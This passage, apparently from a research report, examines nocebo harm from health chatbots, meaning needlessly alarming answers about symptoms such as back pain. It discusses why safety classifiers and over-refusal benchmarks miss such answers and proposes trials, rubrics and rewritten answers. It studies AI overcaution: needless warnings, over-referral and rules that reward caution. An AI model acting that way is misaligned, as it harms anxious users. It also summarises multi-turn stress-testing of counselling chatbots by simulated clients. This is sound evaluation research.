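The calm answer is slightly more likely to fail than the alarming one. It tells the woman that moving is safe even when it hurts, and AILuminate forbids statements that dangerous activities are categorically safe. Moving isn't dangerous for someone with ordinary back pain, so the sentence should pass, but a strict annotator might hesitate. An annotator would have less reason to hesitate over the alarming answer, because it leads with the dangers and tells her to expect pain.

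Llama Guard's rule is stricter as written, since it prohibits models from giving any specialised medical advice. It would reject both answers if applied literally, but would probably allow both if interpreted in the spirit of the MLCommons rules it comes from. Developers can also leave the category out, and a company that runs a health chatbot would have to either do that or rewrite it.

Nothing in the written definitions supports scoring the alarming answer higher. One of these systems might still do so, because a trained classifier's scores don't always match its written rules.

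### What the score leaves out

The mismatch is easier to see when the two quantities are written side by side:

classifier score = probability that this answer breaks a rule

nocebo harm = expected symptoms after this answer − expected symptoms after another answer the chatbot could have given

Suppose that people like the woman would rate their pain that evening at 5.0 out of 10, on average, after the alarming answer and 4.6 after the calm one. Choosing the alarming answer then does 0.4 points of harm. A perfect classifier would still score both answers 0, because neither breaks a rule. Better training cannot fix this, since the classifier already makes no errors. Lowering the threshold far enough to flag the alarming answer would also flag the calm one, along with many harmless answers.

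The harm is the difference in effect between two answers, so nobody can judge it from one answer alone. The alarming answer might do less harm than refusing to answer and leaving the woman to search the web for "back pain tumour". The difference also includes any relief from the calm answer, so it isn't strictly a nocebo effect, but it's the useful comparison for a chatbot that has to say something.

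### Why such answers get through

On these lists, accuracy either doesn't matter or counts in a text's favour. The rules against defamation apply only to false statements, and the AILuminate rule on medical advice applies whether or not the advice is true. Yet the alarming answer contains no false sentences and misleads through order and emphasis. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out that an answer can create a harmful false belief by omitting critical information. Its medical example, however, is false reassurance. Someone with a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision asks whether their health is at risk and is told they are "probably just hungover", although these can be signs of an aneurysm.

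The harm also depends on who is reading. A medical student could read the alarming answer and feel no pain, while a man who has already looked up his back pain twenty times that evening might be in severe pain by bedtime. A classifier that sees only the text has to give the answer the same score for both readers. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of how researchers usually sort the risks of LLMs in public health. It argues that sorting by type of content, such as misinformation or hate speech, is not enough, and that finding harmful content is only a first step towards working out its consequences for particular people.

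A long conversation can cause harm even when no single message is harmful. One reply like the one that gave Pan new blood pressure criteria to check is harmless and perhaps even sensible, but fifty such replies could keep a person measuring for months. Llama Guard can use earlier messages as context, but under its standard instructions it assesses only whether the last message is unsafe. AILuminate uses single prompts, and MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges that the benchmark does not test sustained interactions.

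Classifiers can also miss harm that is small for each person but large in total. If ten million people read needlessly alarming answers, and their pain that evening was on average one point out of ten higher than it would have been after calmer ones, the total would be ten million points, as much as if two million people had each gained five points. At the rate people ask ChatGPT about health, it could write ten million answers in well under a day. None of the alarming answers would break a rule, so a count of violations would stay at zero.

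One point is probably too high for back pain that lasts for weeks, judging by the trials of scan reports and pain education. If the rise were a tenth of a point, the total would be one million points. It's also debatable whether small pains add up in this way, since few people would notice a tenth of a point and most would forget it by morning. The total matters more if a small average includes a few people who suffer badly, but a classifier that reads answers one at a time can't detect them either.

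Finally, the rules treat caution as a sign of safety. AILuminate penalises an answer for calling dangerous things safe but not for calling safe things dangerous. A mention of risk can even count as the disclaimer an answer needs in order to pass. If a developer trained a chatbot to score well under such rules, adding a warning would often raise its score and almost never lower it. This could be one reason for the over-caution that some researchers have found in chatbots' health answers, although nobody has shown that these rules caused it.

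### Why over-refusal tests miss it too

Existing tests for excessive caution look for chatbots that refuse to answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful response when a safe one is possible. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for because the question mentions shoplifting.

To generate many such cases, Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite each one as several harmless prompts that a chatbot might still reject. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including violence, privacy and hate. The researchers also selected about 1,000 especially hard ones and added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

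In a test of 32 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts usually rejected more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89). Newer models tended to refuse less, but all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

For the full set of prompts, Cui and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and for the hard ones they asked GPT-4 whether the model had refused. The alarming answer contains no refusal and addresses the woman's question in detail, so it would count as a success. Her question would also be unlikely to appear in the test, because it doesn't resemble a harmful request.

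A developer could improve a chatbot's over-refusal score while making its health answers more frightening. For example, a chatbot that used to decline questions about chest pain would refuse less if it now answered them with a list of fatal causes.

### Adding the missing category

Developers could extend the lists. Llama Guard makes this easy because developers can write their own categories into its instructions. For example, they could add a category for "needlessly alarming health information", define it as naming rare and serious causes without saying how rare they are, and supply some examples.

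Existing research could inform such a category. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems who said that a chatbot had affected them badly. It used their accounts to list 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 features of users' circumstances that could make harm more likely. The behaviours cover both the content of an answer and how the chatbot delivers it. One participant asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and got distressing personal details about patients instead.

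About half of the incidents interfered with people's daily activities. The survey included only people who had had a bad experience, so it cannot show how common such incidents are, and it did not establish that the chatbot caused the distress. Still, real incidents are a better starting point for a hazard list than guesses. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analyses 185 reports of mental health harm that people believed chatbots had contributed to, notes that most evaluations of chatbots in this area use no data on real-world harm.

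A new category would probably catch some bad answers, including the alarming one about back pain, but the word "needlessly" makes it hard to apply. The same list of fatal causes is appropriate for a man with crushing chest pain and harmful for a student who has pulled a muscle, so raters must know the medicine and imagine a better answer before they can label this one. They may disagree, as Guo and colleagues found when two people tagged answers that told users to monitor their symptoms. A classifier trained on inconsistent labels will learn some of the inconsistency.

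### Testing answers against a user's profile

Another approach is to judge each answer with a particular user in mind. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, U-SafeBench. It pairs 157 user profiles, most of them medical conditions or criminal records, with requests that are harmless from most people but risky from that user. For example, the dangerous dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem could be useful general information, but it could also help a person with depression plan an overdose.

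In the study, 18 models each received a user profile and a request, and on average they refused 18.6% of the 1,507 risky combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8%. Three versions of Llama Guard refused only 4.4% to 5.8%, and just 0% to 0.3% where the risk was to physical health. This is good evidence that a classifier built around general rules can miss harm that depends on the reader, even when it is given a description of that reader.

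U-SafeBench would not solve the problem of nocebo effects, though, because it counts only refusal as safe. Refusing to answer the woman with the sore back would leave her worried and could delay her care if she had one of the emergency signs. She needs a better answer, and a test that scores only whether the model refuses or complies cannot reward one.

In and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the model knows the user's profile. Many people with health anxiety don't mention it, and some don't know they have it. A model could try to infer it from earlier conversations, as they suggest, but a wrong guess can also do harm. Tailoring responses to a user's profile could also go too far. For example, the benchmark requires a shopping agent to refuse to buy margarita ingredients for a user with depression. A similar rule for health anxiety might deny ordinary medical information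 to anyone with the diagnosis.

### Using a language model to judge whole conversations

The most promising response is to have an LLM read an entire conversation and judge its likely effect. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) did this for mental health counselling. One LLM played a client, with a psychological profile based on clinical models, and talked for up to ten turns with the chatbot under test, which played the counsellor. An LLM judge then rated the harm in the conversation from 1 to 5, and any rating of 2 or more counted as a failure.

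Two of the seven types of harm resemble the concerns about health chatbots. "Overpathologizing" means treating normal reactions as signs of a disorder, for example by recommending a full psychiatric evaluation on little evidence. "Dependency induction" includes reassuring the client so much that they come to rely on the counsellor. Neither is among the harm categories used by Llama Guard, AILuminate or OpenAI's moderation model.

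The results support the idea that some harms take several turns to develop. With the full method, the simulated client got Gemini 2.5 Flash to fail in 98% of attempts, but this fell to 16% without the multi-turn conversation. The rate fell from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1 and from 98% to 50% for GPT-3.5. These rates don't measure how often chatbots harm real clients, since the simulated client was trying to provoke failures and revised its approach up to five times.

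It's less clear that the judge can be trusted. It agreed with two human annotators trained in counselling or psychology on 87% and 80% of cases, but most of the cases were harmful, so a judge that called nearly everything harmful would also have agreed with them often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 and 0.39. When Lee and colleagues had a model from another company judge the same chatbots' replies, the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on the chatbot, which for most of the chatbots was no better than a coin toss.

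Unlike a list of hazards, an LLM judge could still read both back-pain answers, along with what the woman had said about herself, and pick the one less likely to frighten her. It would probably choose correctly in such a clear case. Choosing between answers is also much closer to what the formula for nocebo harm requires than scoring one answer alone. But the judge would be predicting fear, and a frightening answer doesn't always make symptoms worse. For example, a judge would very likely have called the warning about the dummy cream harmful, although it did not make people itch more.

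## How the harm could be measured

To find out whether chatbots' answers cause nocebo effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people with a real symptom to receive differently worded answers, then ask how they feel. Developers will mostly use cheaper tests, such as scoring the text of an answer or having a language model play the patient. Those tests can show that an answer is frightening or encourages more checking, but nobody will know how well they predict worse symptoms until someone compares their results with those of a trial.

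### A trial that could settle the question

The researchers would recruit adults with an ordinary, harmless symptom, such as a backache that has lasted a week or two. A clinician would check each volunteer for signs of a serious cause and refer anyone who had them. The others would rate their pain and worry, and a computer would then randomly assign them to one of three groups. Two groups would describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which would give one group alarming answers and the other calm answers. The third group would fill in the questionnaires without using a chatbot.

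The alarming and calm answers must contain the same facts and emergency signs, and be about equally long. Clinicians could check this, and other readers could confirm that the alarming answer is more threatening. It would be better to take 20 alarming answers from real chatbots and rewrite each one calmly, because with only one pair, a single unlucky phrase could produce the result. Prepared answers may be less convincing than live ones because they are less personal, but the researchers would know exactly what everybody had read.

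| Outcome | Straight after reading | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pain | Pain expected tomorrow and next week | Pain expected over the next month |
| Felt pain | Pain now, at rest and when bending | Average pain over the week |
| Anxiety | Anxiety now | Anxiety over the week |
| Catastrophising | A few questions | The full Pain Catastrophizing Scale |
| Checking | Wish to look up more | Searches, repeated questions and self-examinations |
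| Activity | Plans for the next day | Step counts and days off work |
| Use of care | Wish for a scan or appointment | Visits, scans and painkillers |

The researchers should commit to felt pain as the main outcome before they start. If they tested all seven outcomes separately at the 5% level and the answers affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would still be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷), assuming the outcomes were independent.

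Asking people how much pain they expect might make them expect pain. To check, researchers could ask only a random half of each group and see whether that half felt worse than the other half.

### What each comparison would show

Suppose average pain that evening is 5.0 out of 10 after the alarming answer, 4.8 without a chatbot and 4.6 after the calm answer. The nocebo effect is the 0.2-point difference between the alarming answer and no chatbot. The two answers differ by 0.4 points, but half of that is relief from the calm answer.

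Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't could hide a nocebo effect, because describing a symptom and getting a quick reply may be comforting whatever the reply contains. If that comfort cancelled out the harm, the researchers would wrongly conclude that alarming wording is harmless.

Druart and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, argue that a control may need to match a chatbot in time, attention, appearance and interactivity. Their paper is the protocol for a review of trials that have tested LLM chatbots on patients since January 2023. They plan to record what each control group did, whether the researchers justified their choice of control and whether it dealt adequately with placebo effects. They expect to find many poorly matched controls, but the protocol contains no findings because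 they published it in March, before screening any studies.

A fourth group could chat about something unrelated, such as the week's meals. Comparing it with the alarming group would control for any general effect of using a chatbot. But planning meals might distract people from their backs and reduce their pain, which would make the nocebo effect look too large. A chatbot that asks about the back pain just as thoroughly as the alarming one, but offers no explanation or forecast, would be a closer match. Comparison with each control would measure a slightly different effect, so a large trial should ideally include both this closer match and the group without a chatbot.

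People in any group could also ask their own chatbot at home. The researchers can't realistically forbid this for a week, and further searching is one of the things they want to measure. The ratings taken straight after reading are therefore the best test of the answer itself. Later ratings measure the combined effect of the answer and whatever it led people to do, which matters more to patients.

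### Limiting reporting bias

Participants may report more pain after an alarming answer because they think the researchers expect it. The researchers could reduce this by describing the trial as a study of how people use health information, which is true but incomplete, and by not telling participants that other people read a different version. They could also ask about pain in a separate app, among questions about sleep, mood and work, so that the questions don't look like a test of the chatbot.

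The researchers could also show the alarming answer to people outside the trial and ask them to guess how readers would rate their pain. If the guesses matched the results, politeness would remain a possible explanation. Politeness would be less plausible if the outsiders expected no change but readers still reported more pain.

Step counts and a bending test are harder to adjust out of politeness than reported pain, but they don't measure pain directly. Someone may walk less because the chatbot's answer made them afraid to move, even though their back feels the same. A drop in activity would therefore support a reported rise in pain but not prove it.

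### How many people it would take

A trial's power is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two averages needs roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages. The table assumes that pain ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points out of 10.

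| Effect size d | Difference in pain | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 point | 63 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 points | 390 | 1,180 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 points | 1,570 | 4,710 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people a trial needs. In the invented results above, the difference between the two answers has a d of 0.2, so 390 people per group would be enough to detect it. The nocebo effect has a d of only 0.1, and a trial of that size would have about a 29% chance of detecting it. Such a trial would probably show that wording matters but leave open whether the alarming wording does harm.

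In the Sydney study, the short warning about a nasal spray had an effect of d = 0.79, which a trial could detect with only 25 people per group. Planning on an effect that large would be a mistake, because the trials of scan results and pain education suggest that wording shifts lasting back pain by well under one point.

Adjusting for each person's starting pain reduces the number of participants needed. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the number falls by 36% (0.6²), from 1,570 per group to about 1,000. Dropouts raise it again. With the full 1,570 per group and no adjustment, a result of exactly zero would still be informative, because the confidence interval would run only from −0.14 to 0.14 points.

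A trial could rule out a large average effect without ruling out serious harm to a few people, so the researchers should also report how many people in each group got worse by at least two points. Testing whether health anxiety makes the effect larger would require about four times as many participants, assuming that half of them had health anxiety and that the effect differed between the two halves by as much as the overall average effect.

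### Whether researchers may frighten people

A trial that deliberately gives people alarming answers needs a good justification. Greco and Risso raised a similar concern about the Indian trial of gloomy scan explanations. The best defence is that chatbots already give such answers, and researchers cannot measure the harm without comparing them with other answers. This defence works only if the trial's answers are no more alarming than those that real products give.

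People with health anxiety are the most important participants to study, but they are also the most likely to be distressed for a week or a month because of the trial. The researchers could begin with people who worry little about their health and include anxious people only if the first results are reassuring. A clinician could contact anyone whose anxiety rises sharply.

Consent and debriefing are also difficult. A consent form that warns of worrying answers may cause worry, though equally in every group. Ethics committees usually want researchers to correct a misleading impression quickly, but correcting the alarming answer on the same day would make the one-week results meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to give all participants a number to call from the start, and to send each of them the calm answer after a week or as soon as they become very distressed.

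Testing calmer wording against a product's normal answers avoids most of these problems. Half of the users who agree to take part would get the usual answer and half a calmer version with the same facts, so nobody would get anything more alarming than usual. A developer could also run a much larger trial. Detecting an effect size of d = 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per group. If one user in a hundred answered the follow-up questions, the developer would need about 630,000 users per group, which is a small number for a product like ChatGPT. But the comparison would be biased if calmer answers changed who responded.

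This test would measure the benefit of changing the wording but could not isolate a nocebo effect, because everyone gets an answer. The developer could partly solve this by asking a random half of users to rate their symptom just before the answer appears and the other half just after they have read it. Everyone would still get an answer, and the difference between the two groups' ratings would measure its immediate effect, though not how people felt the next morning.

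The calmer version must also send people with emergencies to hospital just as reliably. Because emergencies are rare, a trial could easily miss a problem. If none of 1,570 users came to harm through a delay, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 520 (3 ÷ 1,570, a standard approximation for the upper limit), so developers would also need to test the calmer wording on many written emergency cases.

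### What trials with people have measured so far

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial of about 1,300 people by Andrew Bean and colleagues in Nature Medicine, shows why testing a chatbot alone is not enough. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, the chatbots named the right condition 94% of the time when the researchers entered the full medical scenario. Members of the public who described the scenarios to the chatbots in their own words identified the right condition only about 34% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home, mainly Google.

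In about half of the failed conversations, the participant had apparently left out important information. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the same bad headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and learned that it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. The other did not mention this and was advised to rest in a dark room.

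The scenarios were invented and the models are now old. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, so the gap may well be smaller today. But the finding is a strong reason not to assume that a chatbot will answer a frightened person calmly just because it answers tidy test questions calmly. Tests could also overstate the harm, if people ignore the alarming parts of an answer that a test would mark as harmful.

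A larger trial in China, registered as NCT07250516, compared the chatbot DeepSeek with ordinary search engines. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (Huazhong University of Science and Technology) gives the final enrolment as 6,360. Participants each read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and how urgently the patient needed care, used DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. According to the registry details on Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, the outcomes were the accuracy of the diagnosis and choice of care, measured in the same session. Anxiety, expectations and symptoms were not listed as outcomes.

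The study ended in July 2025, but no results appear to have been published. Its sponsor did not register it until November 2025, so the registry entry cannot show that the researchers chose the outcomes in advance. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but excluded search engine users only if they finished in under three, which could make the remaining groups less comparable.

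The trial is mainly a missed opportunity for research on nocebo effects. The researchers could easily have added the anxiety question that Levine and Mehrotra used, which would have produced a large comparison of anxiety after using a chatbot and after using a search engine, though still among people imagining an illness. The trial does show that researchers can recruit more than 6,000 people for such an experiment in about two months.

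Researchers can also measure how real patients react. In the Sichuan hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues found that patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied overall, found it harder to communicate with their doctors and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Their doctors also thought they were less compliant, but found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. A survey like this could also have included two questions about pain and worry.

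### Rubrics and LLM judges

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Clinicians can apply it, or an LLM judge can, much more cheaply. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. A grader using a rubric can identify features of the text, such as a missing emergency sign or a frightening cause with no mention of how rare it is, but only if the rubric includes a criterion for them.

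Existing criteria tend to test for too little caution. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which proposes using rubric scores as rewards in training, has five criteria on safety and urgency, covering unsafe advice, clinical urgency, life-threatening conditions and other potentially important diagnoses. An answer could earn credit for naming fracture, infection and tumour without saying how likely each one is. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), an answer loses a point for safety if it "could be more cautious or explicit". The rubric scores reassurance separately, so a developer could at least see when an answer becomes more cautious and less reassuring.

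In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score 49 models on emotional support, including in conversations about health anxiety. One criterion, "advice restraint", measures whether a model holds back advice when the user wants to be heard. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the advice restraint score fell by 2.4 points out of 10, while the average across all nine criteria fell by 0.3. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the change. GPT-5.4 later regained most of the loss.

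In one scenario, a user with a lump near the collarbone asks for reassurance. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 for advice restraint and GPT-5 scored 4.5. A doctor should examine a persistent lump there, and a chatbot that only listened could delay a cancer diagnosis, so the lower score does not establish that GPT-5 gave the worse answer. A rubric for health answers has to reward both calm wording and necessary advice.

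Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that a rubric measures what it should. On 74 conversations between real people, the ratings from Huang and colleagues' main judge had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with those from three judges from other model families, but only about 0.40 with ratings by the people involved, or 0.15 on a stricter measure. Human raters don't agree well on such questions either, so part of the problem is that conversation quality is hard to rate.

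Concrete criteria should make scoring more consistent. When two people tagged ten of the health answers that Guo and colleagues collected, they agreed fairly well on which ones emphasised worst-case outcomes (kappa 0.74) but no better than chance on which ones reinforced "what if" thinking (kappa 0.00). Huang and colleagues found that replacing vague criteria with things to count removed 85% of the spread between strong judges' scores, though it barely helped a weak judge. A nocebo rubric could have judges count the serious causes listed in an answer with no indication of how common they are, the new symptoms the reader is told to expect, and the instructions to monitor something with no indication of when to stop.

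Huang and colleagues also tested their rubric on five versions of one model, each instructed to behave in a known way, such as flattering the user or always pushing advice. The version designed to be ideal scored highest on every criterion, and 13 of 16 more specific predictions were correct. Researchers could test a nocebo rubric the same way, by instructing a model to be needlessly alarming, suitably calm or dangerously reassuring and checking whether the scores distinguish the three.

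That would validate the rubric as a measure of text, but to validate it as a measure of harm, researchers would need to show that answers with worse scores make people feel worse. They could make a rough first attempt with the trial's 40 answers. If 3,140 people each read one answer, each answer would have about 78 readers, and the average pain after each would have a standard error of about 0.23 points. That is about as large as the differences the rubric would have to predict, so researchers could detect a broad trend but could not reliably rank individual answers.

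### Simulated patients

Researchers can test long conversations without frightening anyone by having a language model play the patient. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) includes a medical test in which simulated patients communicate in one of four styles: accurate, hypochondriac, minimising or cyberchondriac. The model under test has to judge how urgently each patient needs care. The right answer depends only on the underlying illness, so any change in the model's judgement due to the patient's style is an error.

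Samanta and colleagues tested seven fairly small open models. The larger ones were better at recognising a patient's style but did not reliably judge urgency better, and they tended to rate moderately urgent cases closer to the extremes. The models also made worse judgements when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence. This kind of test can detect whether anxious language makes a chatbot rate a case as more urgent than the symptoms warrant, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot's answer affects the patient.

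In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to test what happens after a chatbot answers. They ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using scenarios written by clinicians, including one about a neck lump and compulsive searching. They copied each conversation at a chosen point and gave the teenager a different reply in each copy. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limit instead of accepting it, failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Researchers could use the same method to study reassurance-seeking, with a simulated user who accepts a calm answer in one copy and asks again in the other.

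Some simulations also track the patient's simulated feelings. For *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) ran 369 therapy sessions in which software updated each simulated patient's hopelessness and confidence as the conversation went on. A similar system could track expected pain after each message, but its output would be a language model's prediction of how a person would react, and it could be wrong in the same way as an LLM judge. Steenstra and colleagues note that no study has shown that assessments with human actors playing patients can detect or predict iatrogenic harm.

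Researchers can at least check that a simulated patient behaves as intended. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, gave seven simulated people specified personalities and had other models infer these from the conversations. With the best simulator, the inferred traits correlated with the specified ones at 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the researchers removed the personality from the instructions. The reliability of the ratings was 0.71 for a single judge model and 0.91 for the average of four. But the models may share stereotypes of an anxious person, so their agreement doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. To test that, researchers would have to give the same chatbot answers to real people with high and low health anxiety and compare their reactions with the simulation's.

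### Usage logs and incident reports

Logs record what real users do in the chat, including how often they return to the same symptom and whether they ask again soon after a calm answer, but they omit nearly everything that happens outside it. In the blood pressure episode that Pan and colleagues describe, the log would have shown only three of Pan's measurements if he hadn't mentioned the rest, and some of his conversations ended while he was still checking. Researchers also cannot tell from a log whether someone stopped asking because they felt better, or because they went to hospital or opened another chatbot.

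The words people use might reveal more. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, people whose chatbot drew on wearable-device data used more words about the body and health than people with an ordinary version (1.76% of their words against 1.45%, d = 0.56). They may have been paying more attention to their bodies, or partly repeating the chatbot's vocabulary. To validate such a measure, researchers would need volunteers who share their chat logs and keep a symptom diary. They could then test whether repeated questions or bodily words predict worse symptoms the next day, after accounting for how bad the symptoms already were.

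Incident reports are best at revealing rare and severe harm that nobody thought to test for. The bromide poisoning came to light because doctors published the case. Reports are much worse at detecting nocebo effects, because a person whose back hurts more after an alarming answer will usually attribute the pain to the back problem, not the answer. Reports also cannot be used to calculate how often harm occurs, since nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. The number of reports can also jump with publicity, as it did after the change to New Zealand's thyroid tablets.

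A report would be more useful if it included the full conversation, with the user's permission, and ratings of the symptom before and after the conversation. Clinicians who did not know what the user blamed could then judge whether the illness itself explains the change. If many reports described the same kind of answer, a developer could test a calmer version against the normal one.

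## How a health chatbot could be designed to avoid it

A developer who wants to prevent nocebo effects has to make two decisions that people often confuse. The first is how likely a serious illness must be before the chatbot sends someone to a doctor. The second is how to word the answer, both for people it sends to a doctor and for people it tells to stay at home.

### Whom to send, and what to tell them

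Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a headache, and 100 of them have a serious cause such as bleeding in the brain. The developer can choose between a cautious rule and a looser one.

| | Cautious rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill people sent to urgent care | 98 | 95 |
| Seriously ill people missed | 2 | 5 |
| Other people sent to urgent care | 50,000 | 10,000 |
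| Chance that someone sent is seriously ill | 1 in 511 | 1 in 106 |

The cautious rule finds three more people with a serious illness but sends 40,000 more people to urgent care unnecessarily, or about 13,300 for each extra case. Each of these visits takes time and money, and may lead to an unnecessary scan. The extra patients also make people with real emergencies wait longer. But a person with a missed brain haemorrhage can die. Whether finding three more cases justifies 40,000 visits depends on how much harm a delay would do and how full the hospitals are.

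Better wording does not change any of these numbers. A woman whose headache came on suddenly could read "This may be a brain haemorrhage. Go to hospital now." or "Most headaches are harmless, but one that starts this suddenly needs a check. Go to hospital now." Both answers give the same urgent advice, but the second might make some people less likely to go, so a developer would have to test that.

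If the chatbot tells people which changes mean they should go to hospital, some of the five missed by the looser rule may still get there in time.

A chatbot can reduce both kinds of error at once only by getting better at telling ill people from well ones, which often takes more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 24-year-old man with a three-day sore throat. When it had only his symptoms, it told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 tests. When it also had a negative test for strep throat and a normal blood count, it told him to stay at home every time.

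Sometimes the chatbot only needs to read the question more carefully. Guo and colleagues asked whether a small, deep wound from a softball bat could cause rabies, given that bats carry the disease. Gemini usually advised immediate medical attention, while GPT-5 identified the bat as sports equipment.

### The dispute over caution

Guo and colleagues argue that excessive caution is unethical as well as harmful. They say it can worsen anxiety, which can lead people to damage their skin with cleaning, avoid clinics for fear of infection or have risky tests they don't need. They also suspect that some of the caution exists to protect companies from lawsuits, and argue that a company that frightens anxious users for this reason is treating them as a means to its own ends.

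Guo and colleagues agree with the clinical advice that people with health anxiety or OCD shouldn't ask chatbots for reassurance, but they don't think it excuses developers. Many of the people at risk don't know that they should stay away. Guo and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 4% of people who searched online about their health knew that it could be bad for them. In two other studies they cite, people with OCD had gone about 5 and 13 years, on average, between their first symptoms and a diagnosis.

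Guo and colleagues argue that a chatbot can spare anxious people needless worry without making anyone else less safe. They are answering another objection, that caution does less harm overall because a missed emergency is much worse than a needless worry. They add that between 30% and 50% of people who look up health questions may already have health anxiety, so the harm isn't confined to a small minority.

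That last claim is right about wording but only partly right about whom to send to emergency care. A chatbot that sends fewer people without getting better at telling emergencies from other cases will miss more emergencies. It also cannot safely apply a less cautious rule to users who sound anxious, because they can have brain haemorrhages too.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that missed emergencies matter more, because sending too few people for care can delay life-saving treatment, while sending too many mainly uses up health care. This leaves out distress and nocebo effects, but their results are a good reason not to loosen the rules yet. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice changed 13% of the time when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Just over half of all these changes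 were towards less urgent care.

The figure of 33 errors in 64 answers is less general than it sounds, because the answers came from four descriptions of just two conditions. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and the product made no such errors in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Its excess caution was also fairly mild, since it usually recommended an ordinary appointment to people who could have stayed at home and sent none of them to an emergency department.

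*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports a test of six other models on the same four descriptions. In the original format, which required the models to choose one of four levels of care, they recommended too little care in 17% of answers. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a single letter.

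Every free-text answer that counted as an error told the person to see a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day. Many also said when to go to hospital at once. For example, the models told a person with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to check their glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they couldn't check or the readings were high. The scoring counted only the main recommendation, not this safety-net advice. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers judged 20 of them safe.

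The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that the models may have given different advice in each format. Other tests also suggest missed emergencies remain a problem. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, each model gave 50 answers about high-risk breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Given these error rates, developers have a much better case for changing the wording of answers than for sending fewer people to a doctor.

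### The back-pain answer, rewritten

The table shows a rewrite of the alarming answer to the woman with the sore back. It also includes two lines of a kind patients often read, one about worn discs and one telling her to monitor her symptoms.

| Alarming answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| "Back pain can come from a fracture, an infection or a tumour. The chance is 1 in 100." | "This is most likely ordinary back pain. Of 100 people with pain like yours, about 99 have nothing serious and 1 does." |
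| "Some people are still in pain after six weeks." | "Most people are much better within six weeks." |
| "Your discs may be wearing out." | Left out |
| "Expect pain when you move, though this does no damage." | "Moving about is safe, even when it hurts." |
| "Monitor your symptoms closely. Numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine is an emergency." | "Go to an emergency department at once if you become numb around the groin or have trouble passing urine. If you aren't much better in six weeks, make an ordinary appointment." |
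| No choice about further detail | "I can tell you more about the rare causes if you'd like." |

Nobody has tested any of these changes in a chatbot by measuring how readers' symptoms respond. The evidence for them comes from other settings, and some of it is weak.

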